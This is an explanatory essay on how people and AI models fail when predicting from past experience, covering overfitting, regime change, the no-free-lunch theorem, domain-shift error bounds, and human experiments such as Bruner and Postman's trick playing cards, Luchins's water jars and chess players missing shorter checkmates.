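# Predicting from past experience: where people and AI models fail when something new happens

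## The claim, and the terms it needs

Prediction from expectation means using past experience to judge what is likely to happen or likely to be there. People do it when they dress for the weather or finish a friend's sentence. Computer programs that learn from data, including the language models behind chatbots, do it too. It works because the world mostly repeats itself. Some writers on psychology and AI argue that it also makes people and machines fail in the same way, by fitting the past too closely and so missing what is new.

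People reading "Paris in the the spring" aloud often say only one "the" when a line break separates the two. The usual explanation is that long experience of English makes one "the" so much more likely than two that readers report only one. Readers notice a doubled noun far more often, so expectation hides some repeated words better than others.

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and return text, make a similar mistake when they count the parts of familiar things. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair shows a familiar thing as it normally is, and the other shows it with an unusual count, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Sixteen models picked the right count for 91.6% of the normal pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. Of their wrong answers on the altered pictures,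 77% were the usual count. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those figures come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. The researchers ran most of the tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, though switching it on in four of the models added only 3.8 percentage points on the altered pictures. A separate test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), found the same tendency to give the expected answer, and showing the original picture next to the altered one only partly corrected it.

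Both examples are errors caused by expectation, but they do not yet show that people and AI models share a limit. People overlook the doubled "the" but have no trouble with the rabbit.

### Where the expectations come from

A language model gets its expectations from text. Developers start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and train it on an enormous collection of documents. At each point in a document, the network uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the values slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

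Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives a probability for a whole document, so a network that predicts tokens well has also learned which documents are likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors come from fitting this overall distribution of text rather than from producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. In the paper's example, other facts about a stranger don't help to predict their date of birth, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model with only this training should produce false dates for at least a fifth of them.

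Commercial models have gone through further stages of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to those stages, describes the model produced by the first stage as a predictor that continues text and does not answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by showing it which of two answers people preferred, and by letting it learn through trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or code. A current model has therefore learned from its own attempts as well as from other people's writing. The extra stages can change how it handles unfamiliar problems. In controlled experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), adding a middle stage before the trial-and-error stage improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over trial and error alone, with the same amount of computing.

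People's expectations come from experience too. Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Minds*, reviewed 363 articles on human and artificial cognition. They describe the brain as constantly predicting what the senses will deliver and correcting those predictions when the signal arrives. A person's record differs from a model's because it includes sights, touch, actions and their consequences, and far less text. People can also form a concept from one or two examples, though Tremblay and colleagues point out that people draw on years of earlier experience to do so.

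Readers, like language models, predict upcoming words. At first, models that predicted words better also matched human reading data better, but past a certain accuracy the match gets worse, according to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025). The paper attributes this to the models' memory, which far exceeds a reader's, both for the text at hand and for everything in training.

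### The vocabulary of past and new

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a comparable group of past cases. If 30 of the last 100 morning trains on a line ran late, the base rate of lateness is 30%, and a passenger who knows nothing else about tomorrow's train should start from that estimate. The base rate depends on which past cases we choose as comparable, and it may be very different for the last 100 trains on snowy mornings.

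Language models have something like a base rate. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats a thing's share of mentions in the training text as a prior, or starting probability, and shows how a model can favor a frequent association even when the question supports a rarer one. But how often something is mentioned is a poor measure of how often it happens, since newspapers report plane crashes but not safe landings.

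A predictor's training distribution is the range and frequency of the cases it has learned from. People have training distributions too. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) cites an estimate that a person knows about 5,000 faces, and describes people as experts in those faces more than in faces generally. A case is out-of-distribution when it lies outside the range or pattern of the cases learned from, though it may look ordinary to a person. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat people at the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher.

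Extrapolation is prediction beyond the range of the data, while interpolation is prediction between known points. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) places the boundary at the "envelope" of the training data. Isaac Newton's laws of motion are the standard example of successful extrapolation, since they gave correct predictions in many domains Newton had never experienced. The word "generalisation" can obscure the distinction, because in machine learning it usually refers to performance on new cases from the same source as the training cases. Doing very well on those cases doesn't show whether a system can extrapolate.

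Overfitting is a different fault, in which a predictor fits accidental features of past data and so predicts new data worse. *5 AI Failure Modes Shared By Humans* (Leslie, 2025) compares it to a cook who has memorized every step in a recipe book but makes a mess of anything outside it, and suggests that people overfit to their own lives. The essay's analogy has no measurements behind it, but the statistical idea is precise. Suppose a parabola plus some random noise produced a set of points. A straight line can't follow the bend. A very flexible curve can pass through every point, noise included, and then miss the next one by a wide margin. The parabola itself predicts new points well, even outside the original range, provided the same rule holds there.

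Hasson and colleagues think this textbook account misleads when the network is huge and the data are dense. Such a network can match its training data closely, predict accurately between the points, and still fail beyond them. So the complaint that a predictor "fits the past too closely" may mean either that it learned accidents of the data or that it fails on cases beyond the data. The rabbit pictures show why it helps to separate these problems. The models applied a sound regularity, that rabbits have two ears, to a picture that contradicted it, which is not overfitting in the strict sense.

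A regime change is a change in the process that generates the data, so that the old pattern no longer holds. For example, a commuter may have caught the 8:10 train for years when the company changes the timetable. The platform and the morning look the same, but the commuter's prediction is now wrong. If x stands for the circumstances and y for the outcome, a regime change alters the probability of y given x, and x can still look ordinary. In an out-of-distribution case, x itself is unfamiliar. Collecting more data from before the change would only make the commuter more confident in the old timetable.

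Contamination is the presence of test answers, or of later knowledge, in a model's training data. It makes a model appear to have solved a new problem when the problem was already familiar. A model that learned from text written in 2025 can "forecast" a 2024 election from memory. One way to detect contamination is to change a famous question so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this with optical illusions in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version, the two really do differ in size. Five leading models of early 2025 strongly favoured the well-known answers and scored no better than chance. *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes another safeguard used by the AI researcher François Chollet, who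 kept test puzzles off the internet so that no model could train on them.

### Five kinds of novelty

"New" covers cases that make very different demands, and a predictor may cope with one and fail at another.

- A new instance of a known kind is the mildest, for example a face one has never seen. FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Hasson and colleagues discuss, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people and could then tell apart people who were in none of them.
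- A strength beyond the record is a familiar quantity at an unfamiliar size, such as a flood higher than any mark on the gauge. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) poses the same problem with strings of symbols. Networks learned a rule from strings of 1 to 40 symbols and then faced strings of up to 500. With a design based on spatial memory, 27 of the 30 runs that had fitted the short strings went on working. None of the 19 fitted runs of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, did so.
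- A new combination of known parts is the rabbit with four ears. Rabbits, ears and the number four are all familiar. The direction of the change matters: the models in *CounterCount* returned the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed, and for 22–36% of those with parts added.
- A changed rule leaves the objects alone and alters what follows from them. A puzzle in the Communications of the ACM column uses an alphabet in which "b" and "u" have traded places, so that the letter after "a" is "u" and the letter after "t" is "b". The puzzle states its new rule openly. In a regime change the predictor usually has to notice for itself.
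- A kind of thing nobody has a category for is hard to illustrate, because people who can describe it have already begun to make a category. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, offers its own product as a candidate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls Claude "a genuinely novel kind of entity" that its training data probably does not reflect. Anyone content to file Claude under computer programs will think it belongs higher up this list.

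Whether a case is a routine new instance or out-of-distribution depends on the predictor's past experience as well as on the case. Hasson and colleagues expect that FaceNet would have been worse at recognising East Asian faces if its developers had left them out of its training images, much as people are often worse at recognising faces of a race they seldom meet. A photograph of an East Asian face that is a routine new instance for the actual network would then have been out-of-distribution.

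### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

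Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding the forecast up to 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.20. Marking answers only as right or wrong discourages this honesty, and Kalai and colleagues blame it for models giving confident answers when "I don't know" would be more accurate.

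The score is much less informative about rare events. If an event happens once in 100 cases, a forecaster who always says 0% averages 0.0100, and one who always says 1%, the true base rate, averages 0.0099. These scores are almost the same, even though the first forecaster treated the event as impossible. Forecasts of a quantity, such as next month's number of infections, need a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades the whole spread of values a forecaster thinks possible.

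### Three positions on the limit

Hasson and colleagues argue that brains and artificial networks both fit their experience directly, and that both predict well within the range of that experience and poorly outside it. Tremblay and colleagues also stress that the two share a statistical basis, but say people adapt more flexibly to new domains.

Felin and Holweg (2024) argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that AI is limited to predicting from data, while people can reason from a theory about causes. According to the Communications of the ACM column, such "counter-to-data" reasoning lets people pursue an idea that seems implausible on the available evidence.

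The remaining view is that the limit comes from particular data and assumptions, not from learning itself. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* takes this view of rules over strings of symbols. It argues that a learner with limited experience can identify a rule that holds far beyond that experience, if the learner's design rules out the wrong alternatives.

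## What theory says about learning from the past

Philosophers have long asked whether the limit lies in learning itself. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies any reasoning from experience, such as expecting the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because a world in which the sun stops rising involves no contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, since it is circular to argue that reasoning from experience will work because it has worked so far.

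In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that even if we ignore Hume and trust that past patterns will continue, we still have to decide which patterns. He invented the word "grue" to show this. A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. An emerald first examined in 2031 will be green if the green pattern continues, but blue if the grue pattern does.

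The observations are the same in both cases, so our preference for green must come from something else. Machine-learning researchers call this an inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a mathematical result related to Hume's argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N) on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Each morning a learner guesses the outcome based on the previous mornings. The table below shows the number of wrong guesses made by two opposite rules. Both rules guess T on the first morning. After that, one guesses the same outcome as the day before, and the other guesses the opposite.

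| History | Wrong guesses, "same as yesterday" | Wrong guesses, "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each rule makes 12 mistakes in 24 guesses. So do all the other rules among the 128 possible ones, because any guess on a given morning is wrong in half of the histories that fit the record so far.

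Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning from examples in general. Let d be the training data, Φ the error on cases outside d, and A and B any two learning rules. If every possible relation between circumstances and outcomes is equally likely, then

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B).

Both rules have the same expected error, whatever the data. For yes-or-no questions it is one half, no better than tossing a coin. This error excludes cases in the training data, since a learner could look those up.

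The weakness is the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly.

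Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he uses the assumption to compare learners, not to describe the world. He concludes that a learner does well only to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it meets. He adds that it isn't enough to say that the assumption is false of the real world. A world with regularities could favour either of the oatmeal rules, and we would still need a reason to think it favours ours.

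Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They keep a weaker claim that needs no assumption about what is likely: every rule that makes predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another such rule does well. This means that every learner needs an inductive bias, and that every inductive bias fails in some situation.

The result applies to people as well as machines. Wolpert gives the example of two scientists who have the same favourite methods. One tests each method on data held back from the fitting and adopts the method that does best, which is called cross-validation. The other adopts the method that does worst. Each scientist follows a fixed procedure from data to prediction, so each counts as a learning algorithm, and neither has an advantage under the theorem. Nobody would choose to work like the second scientist, so scientists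 must share some assumption about the world that favours the first, though Wolpert finds it very hard to write down.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow that the theorem may not apply to people, because it covers definite rules and everyday human reasoning may contain informal elements that no rule captures. Even then, people would have no guarantee of predicting well.

### Why learning works anyway

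In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that real data have a structure that random data lack. They measure this structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Of all strings of ones and zeros of a given length, fewer than one in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 digits shorter than the string, but real data sets usually compress well.

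Neural networks are biased towards the same kind of data. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, and that its larger versions did so more strongly. Untrained networks with random values had the same bias. Even networks designed for photographs could learn from tables of airline delays after the researchers rearranged the tables as images.

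Preferring simple theories lets a learner avoid the limit set by the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not answer Hume's objection to induction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that one can prove induction works after assuming that the world has structure and that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Our only evidence for those assumptions is that they have worked well so far.

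Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Sober, suggest that every prediction needs some assumption but not always the same one, so nobody has to defend a general principle that nature is uniform. A sailor assumes that the tides will stay regular, and a doctor assumes that a drug will act on the next patient as it did on the last hundred. Each can look for evidence about their own assumption. That evidence will rest on further assumptions, so Hume's problem arises again for those, but people do settle such doubts this way in practice.

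### Six points and two curves

Statistics has a formula for how a learner's assumptions affect its errors. Suppose that the outcome at x is a true value f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². A learner sees a sample of past cases and makes a prediction at x. Averaged over all the samples it might have seen,

expected squared error = σ² + (average prediction − f(x))² + variance of the prediction.

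The noise term σ² is the part nobody can predict. The squared term is the bias, or systematic error, which is how far off the learner would be on average if it started afresh with many different samples. The variance is how much its prediction would change from one sample to the next. Flexible learners tend to have less bias than rigid ones but more variance, and overfitting is a problem of variance.

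Suppose a shop opened five months ago. Let x be the number of months since the opening and y the shop's weekly sales in thousands of pounds. The record has six points: (0, 0.1), (1, 0.9), (2, 2.2), (3, 2.8), (4, 4.1) and (5, 4.9). The best-fitting straight line is roughly y = 0.06 + 0.98x, and it misses each point by less than 0.2. A fifth-degree polynomial, a curve with terms up to x⁵, has six adjustable numbers, so it can pass through all six points exactly.

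Halfway through the record, at x = 2.5, both curves give weekly sales of £2,500. At x = 8, the line predicts about £7,900, and the polynomial predicts about −£156,000.

The polynomial has overfitted. If the fourth measurement had been 2.9 instead of 2.8, the polynomial's prediction for month 8 would have moved from −156 to −122, while the line's would have moved by 0.03. If the true relation is y = x and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, neither curve is biased at x = 8, but the line's variance there is about 0.08 and the polynomial's is about 10,000.

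The shopkeeper could have discovered this before month 8 by hiding the last point and fitting both kinds of curve to the other five. For month 5, where the real figure was 4.9, the line predicts 4.99 and the exact curve (now of fourth degree) predicts 10.1. Ways to reduce overfitting include collecting more data, penalizing complicated curves and testing on held-back points like this one.

But suppose the town has only so many customers, and sales stay flat at 5 from month 5 onwards. The line is now wrong too, by about 2.9 at month 8. None of the remedies for overfitting would help, because the line has already passed the held-back test and is about as simple as a curve can be. If the shopkeeper had 600 measurements instead of six from the first five months, the line's variance would almost vanish, but it would still predict 8 when sales are 5. The shopkeeper needs either a measurement from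 after the change or some knowledge of the cause, such as the size of the town.

Overfitting and regime change are therefore different faults with different cures.

### A limit on error when conditions change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how much worse a predictor can get when it moves to new conditions. Their result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Call the old conditions S, for source, and the new ones T, for target. Let H be the set of predictors that the learner can choose from. For any predictor h in H,

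error in T ≤ error in S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The error in S is how often h is wrong under the old conditions, which ordinary testing can estimate.

The distance d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of circumstances look to this kind of learner. Any two predictors in H disagree at some rate in S and at some rate in T. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of predictors, so changes that no predictor in H could pick up do not affect it.

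The last term, λ, is the smallest total of error rate in S plus error rate in T that any single predictor in H achieves. It is small only if one predictor works well in both places.

If a predictor's error in the old conditions is 5%, half of d is 10%, and λ is 4%, then its error in the new conditions is at most 19% and may be much lower.

A developer can estimate d from the circumstances alone, and so can detect that new cases look unfamiliar before knowing any of their outcomes. λ is harder to estimate because it depends on outcomes in the new conditions. For the commuter whose 8:10 train moved to a different time, the mornings look the same as before, so d is zero. But the right answer to "Will a train leave at 8:10?" has changed from always yes to always no. Any rule's error rates in the two periods add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the ceiling on the error is at least 100%. The old record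 therefore guarantees nothing, and the commuter has had no warning of the change.

Ben-David and colleagues also studied how best to combine a few labelled cases from the new conditions with many from the old. The commuter would probably need only one new case, a morning on an empty platform.

### Simple rules that ignore data

People usually have fewer cases to learn from than a machine does, and they remember them less well. Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that this can be an advantage. One of their examples is a rule of thumb called take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person thinks of the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, the person picks that city and ignores the remaining clues. Otherwise, the person tries the next most reliable clue.

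In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule, take-the-best, with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 prediction problems. Regression was right slightly more often on the known cases (77% against 75%), but take-the-best was right more often on new ones (71% against 68%). Gigerenzer and Brighton use the formula above to explain the reversal. They argue that ignoring clues may add some bias, but when examples are scarce it reduces variance by more than enough to compensate. They also found that a more careful version of the rule, which took account of how the clues overlap, fitted the known cases better but predicted new ones worse.

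If people do reason like this, they may be less likely than a flexible program to fit the past too closely. That would be nearly the opposite of the claim that people and machines share this fault. However, the comparison shows only that the rule works, not how often people use it. Programmers can also give a machine the same advantage by making it prefer simple answers.

Ignoring data also doesn't protect against a change in the underlying pattern. Take-the-best ranks its clues by how reliable they have been, so if football clubs started moving to small towns, both it and the regression would misjudge city sizes.

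### The argument that people differ in kind

Felin and Holweg think this way of describing learning fits machines but leaves out what is distinctive about people. On the usual view, a rational person believes things as strongly as the evidence warrants. Felin and Holweg say that new knowledge often starts with a "data-belief asymmetry", in which someone holds a belief that lacks support in the existing data or even contradicts them. The belief leads the person to work out what would have to be true for it to hold, and then run experiments that produce the missing data.

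Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine big enough to carry a person was impossible. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also dismissed the idea. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer of gliding, died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

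Felin and Holweg attribute this to the Wright brothers' theory of what flight requires. The brothers divided the task into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering) and worked on each. For lift, they built a wind tunnel, tested wings of various shapes, and found that some of Lilienthal's published figures were too high. They also studied how birds tilt their wings in a turn, whereas LeConte had looked at birds' weight.

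Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. They argue that it would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of its texts put the Earth at the centre. It would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, because respected people had written a great deal in favour of astrology.

The column in Communications of the ACM applies the same reasoning to business. Airbnb's founders had no data suggesting that people would sleep in strangers' homes, and investors and hotel experts told them so. The founders guessed that the obstacle was trust and built a ratings system to create it, which produced the evidence they had lacked. The column supports its argument with letter puzzles that language models failed to solve and a study of investors who relied on algorithms.

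Theory most strongly supports the part of this argument about causes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a system that models only associations cannot reliably predict what will happen when somebody intervenes. For example, people carrying umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but handing out umbrellas won't make it rain. The economist Robert Lucas made the related argument in 1976 that a model fitted to historical data can fail when a government bases policy on it, because the policy changes the behaviour that produced the data. People who only observe have the same limitation as programs that only observe. According to the same 2026 paper, children learn about causes by physically intervening in the world.

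Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the flight example because the unlikely belief turned out to be right, and that nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. They also say they are describing the AI of their day, and that later systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they have in mind.

Another weakness of the example is that everyone in it is human. LeConte applied a pattern from past data to a case that the data did not cover, which is the mistake that Felin and Holweg attribute to machines. The story shows that some people can avoid that mistake, while others, including very distinguished ones, make it.

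### The argument from non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the stronger claim that no machine will ever match general human intelligence. Their argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all the possible runs. An observer can then learn what to expect in general from one long history. In a non-ergodic process, what an observer sees depends on which path events happened to take.

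The physicist Ole Peters gives the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. If a large number of players each start with £100 and play 100 rounds, they finish with an average of about £13,000 because a few win enormous sums, while the median player finishes with about 50 pence.

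The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that the cases a system handles in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human behaviour and its surroundings, which are non-ergodic. In their view, a low training error therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions on future cases.

The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning, because a process can be non-ergodic in one respect and still contain something stable to learn. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rule of the game never changes. A program that recorded a few hundred rounds would learn the two multipliers and their odds, and could then work out both the average result and the typical one. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not represent real complex systems, which they think contain nothing stable to learn. Their argument depends on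 that claim, and the definition of ergodicity does not establish it.

### Laws that reach beyond their data

People have learned laws from past observations that hold far beyond those observations, whereas both arguments rest on the assumption that what a machine learns from the past works only in similar cases. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier combined Newton's law of gravity with observations of Uranus's irregular path to calculate the position of a planet no one had yet identified. Astronomers in Berlin found the planet, Neptune, within one degree of that position.

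In 1859 Le Verrier used the same law and the same reasoning to try to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and proposed another unseen planet. That planet doesn't exist, and Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that Newton's law is slightly wrong so close to the Sun. Extrapolation succeeds when the assumption behind it still holds in the new situation, and how confident people are in the assumption is a poor guide to whether it does.

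The Wright brothers extrapolated from past data too. They measured small wings in a wind tunnel and used the results, by then only a few months or years old, to design a full-sized aircraft that nobody had flown. They also built on 30 years of earlier research and failure, as Karim Lakhani points out in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a published debate by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026).

This reply shows that learning from the past does not in itself confine a predictor to the past, but not that a language model trained on the texts of 1633 would find the right law. In the shop example, the straight line did better than the polynomial because that happened to be the right shape until sales went flat.

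### An argument that would bind people as well

In the same debate, Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin and Holweg that people also learn only from past experience. If learning only from past data made it impossible to create anything new, the Wright brothers could not have invented their airplane.

Felin and Holweg would say that the brothers produced new data as well as absorbing what already existed. This distinguishes a person with a wind tunnel from a program that has read a fixed collection of text, but the difference lies in the ability to act, which some programs have. A program that chooses an experiment, gets the result and revises its guess is doing what Felin and Holweg describe. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, make a similar point about newer language models, which can try out a line of reasoning, notice a mistake and start again. They think this gives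 the models more ability than Felin and Holweg allow, although they too consider the models' reasoning brittle and short on common sense.

Landgrebe and Smith face the same objection. They hold that the human brain copes with non-ergodic situations "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. But brains learned what they know in the past, in the same unstable world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain does not need a mathematical model of its surroundings, whereas a computer can run only such models. They also accept that the brain is a purely physical system, so on their own account a physical system can cope with novelty. Their argument that a computer can't do the same therefore depends on their claim that nobody will ever obtain a good enough model, whether by writing equations or by training a network.

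In his own contribution to the debate, Felin asks what makes a learner try promising combinations of what is already known, when the possible combinations are endless and most are useless. Felin and Holweg answer that people do this through a talent for forming theories, which they trace to evolution. They quote the philosopher Charles Peirce, who thought that the human mind is naturally adapted to imagining correct theories of some kinds.

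A talent like that is an inductive bias. It also comes from the past, because evolution shaped it through the successes and failures of earlier generations, and it will suit some situations better than others. It may still be a very good one. Felin and Holweg estimate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a large language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as many. Children also learn from what they see and do, but the difference is some evidence that people start with assumptions that help them learn much more from each sentence. That would be an advantage in degree, and people would still depend on experience.

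## Experiments on people whose expectations failed

Assumptions that help people learn quickly should also mislead them when a case breaks the usual pattern. Psychologists have tested this since the 1940s by creating an expectation in the laboratory, or using one people already have, and then presenting something that violates it.

### Playing cards in the wrong colours

In *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which were the wrong colour, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. A device called a tachistoscope displayed each card three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second. After every flash the student reported what they had seen, and a card counted as recognised once the student had named it correctly twice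 in a row.

On average, students needed 28 milliseconds to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a trick card. They recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but at one second they still got about one trick card in ten wrong.

All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as a normal one. They took a red six of spades for either an ordinary black six of spades or an ordinary six of hearts, and most students clearly favoured either the shape or the colour. One called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students gave a compromise colour for red spades and clubs, such as purple, brown or "rusty black". Only 15% did this for normal red cards, although the researchers had painted both kinds with the same slightly muddy red. Sixteen students sometimes couldn't make out the card at all, and another said, "I'm not even sure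 now what a spade looks like!"

Bruner and Postman concluded that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, but someone guessing sensibly from the odds would make many of the same mistakes. Suppose one card in a thousand is a trick card, and what a person sees in a blurred glimpse is 50 times as likely with a trick card as with a normal one. The chance that the card is a trick card is still only about 5%. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Its results were mixed, and Horner and Tung thought they were inconsistent with resistance.

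Whichever explanation is right, some of the contrary evidence did get through. Six students noticed that the symbols were the wrong way up while they were still naming the wrong suit. (In the top half of a card, hearts point down and spades point up.)

### A method that worked before

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on expectations that people had formed only minutes earlier. People had to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In a typical early problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The next few problems can be solved the same way.

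Participants then get a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The practised method still works, but so does a shortcut, 23 − 3. A later problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. The practised method gives 42, and only the shortcut, 28 − 3, works.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reviews the results. More than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shortcut when both methods worked, and 64% then failed the problem that only the shortcut could solve. Only 5% of a comparison group that had skipped the practice problems failed it, so the practice had made an otherwise easy problem hard.

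Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that people who have practised the long method can apply it in seconds, so looking for a shortcut may take more time than it saves. That is a fair defence for missing the shortcut when both methods work, but not for failing the last problem, where the old method gives a wrong answer.

Luchins believed that the amount of practice made no difference after the first problem. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to do between 0 and 40 practice problems. The students then attempted two problems that allowed either the practiced method or a shortcut, one that needed the shortcut, and two more that allowed either.

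| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that needed the shortcut | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Each column represents only 13 or 14 students on average, so small differences between columns mean little, but the overall trend is clear. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half of the students could solve a problem that takes one subtraction. Yet practice had made them faster at the original task. They solved their last practice problem in an average of 18 seconds, compared with 32 seconds for students who had only one practice problem.

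This is probably the closest a laboratory experiment has come to showing a person fit the past too closely. The students had learned a rule that was too narrow for the later problems. It is not quite overfitting in the statistical sense, because the long method correctly solved every practice problem and was not an accident of noisy data.

### Chess players and the familiar checkmate

Repeating one trick forty times is a poor model of real expertise, which comes from years of varied problems. Bilalić and colleagues therefore studied chess players, whose ratings measure their skill precisely. The rating scale has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

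In one experiment, strong chess players had to find the quickest win in a position with two solutions. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence that young players learn early. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. All six grandmasters found the shorter win, as did three of the six international masters, two of the eleven masters and none of the eleven candidate masters.

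The researchers then moved one bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win intact. Every player who had missed the three-move win now found it. For comparison, weaker players saw only this second version. Candidate masters facing the familiar solution did as badly as average players who saw only the second version, and nobody in either group solved the problem. Across the skill levels, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. The groups were small, but a second experiment with 36 other experts and four other positions found a similar drop.

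Other experts did not see this coming. Twelve players who knew both solutions predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

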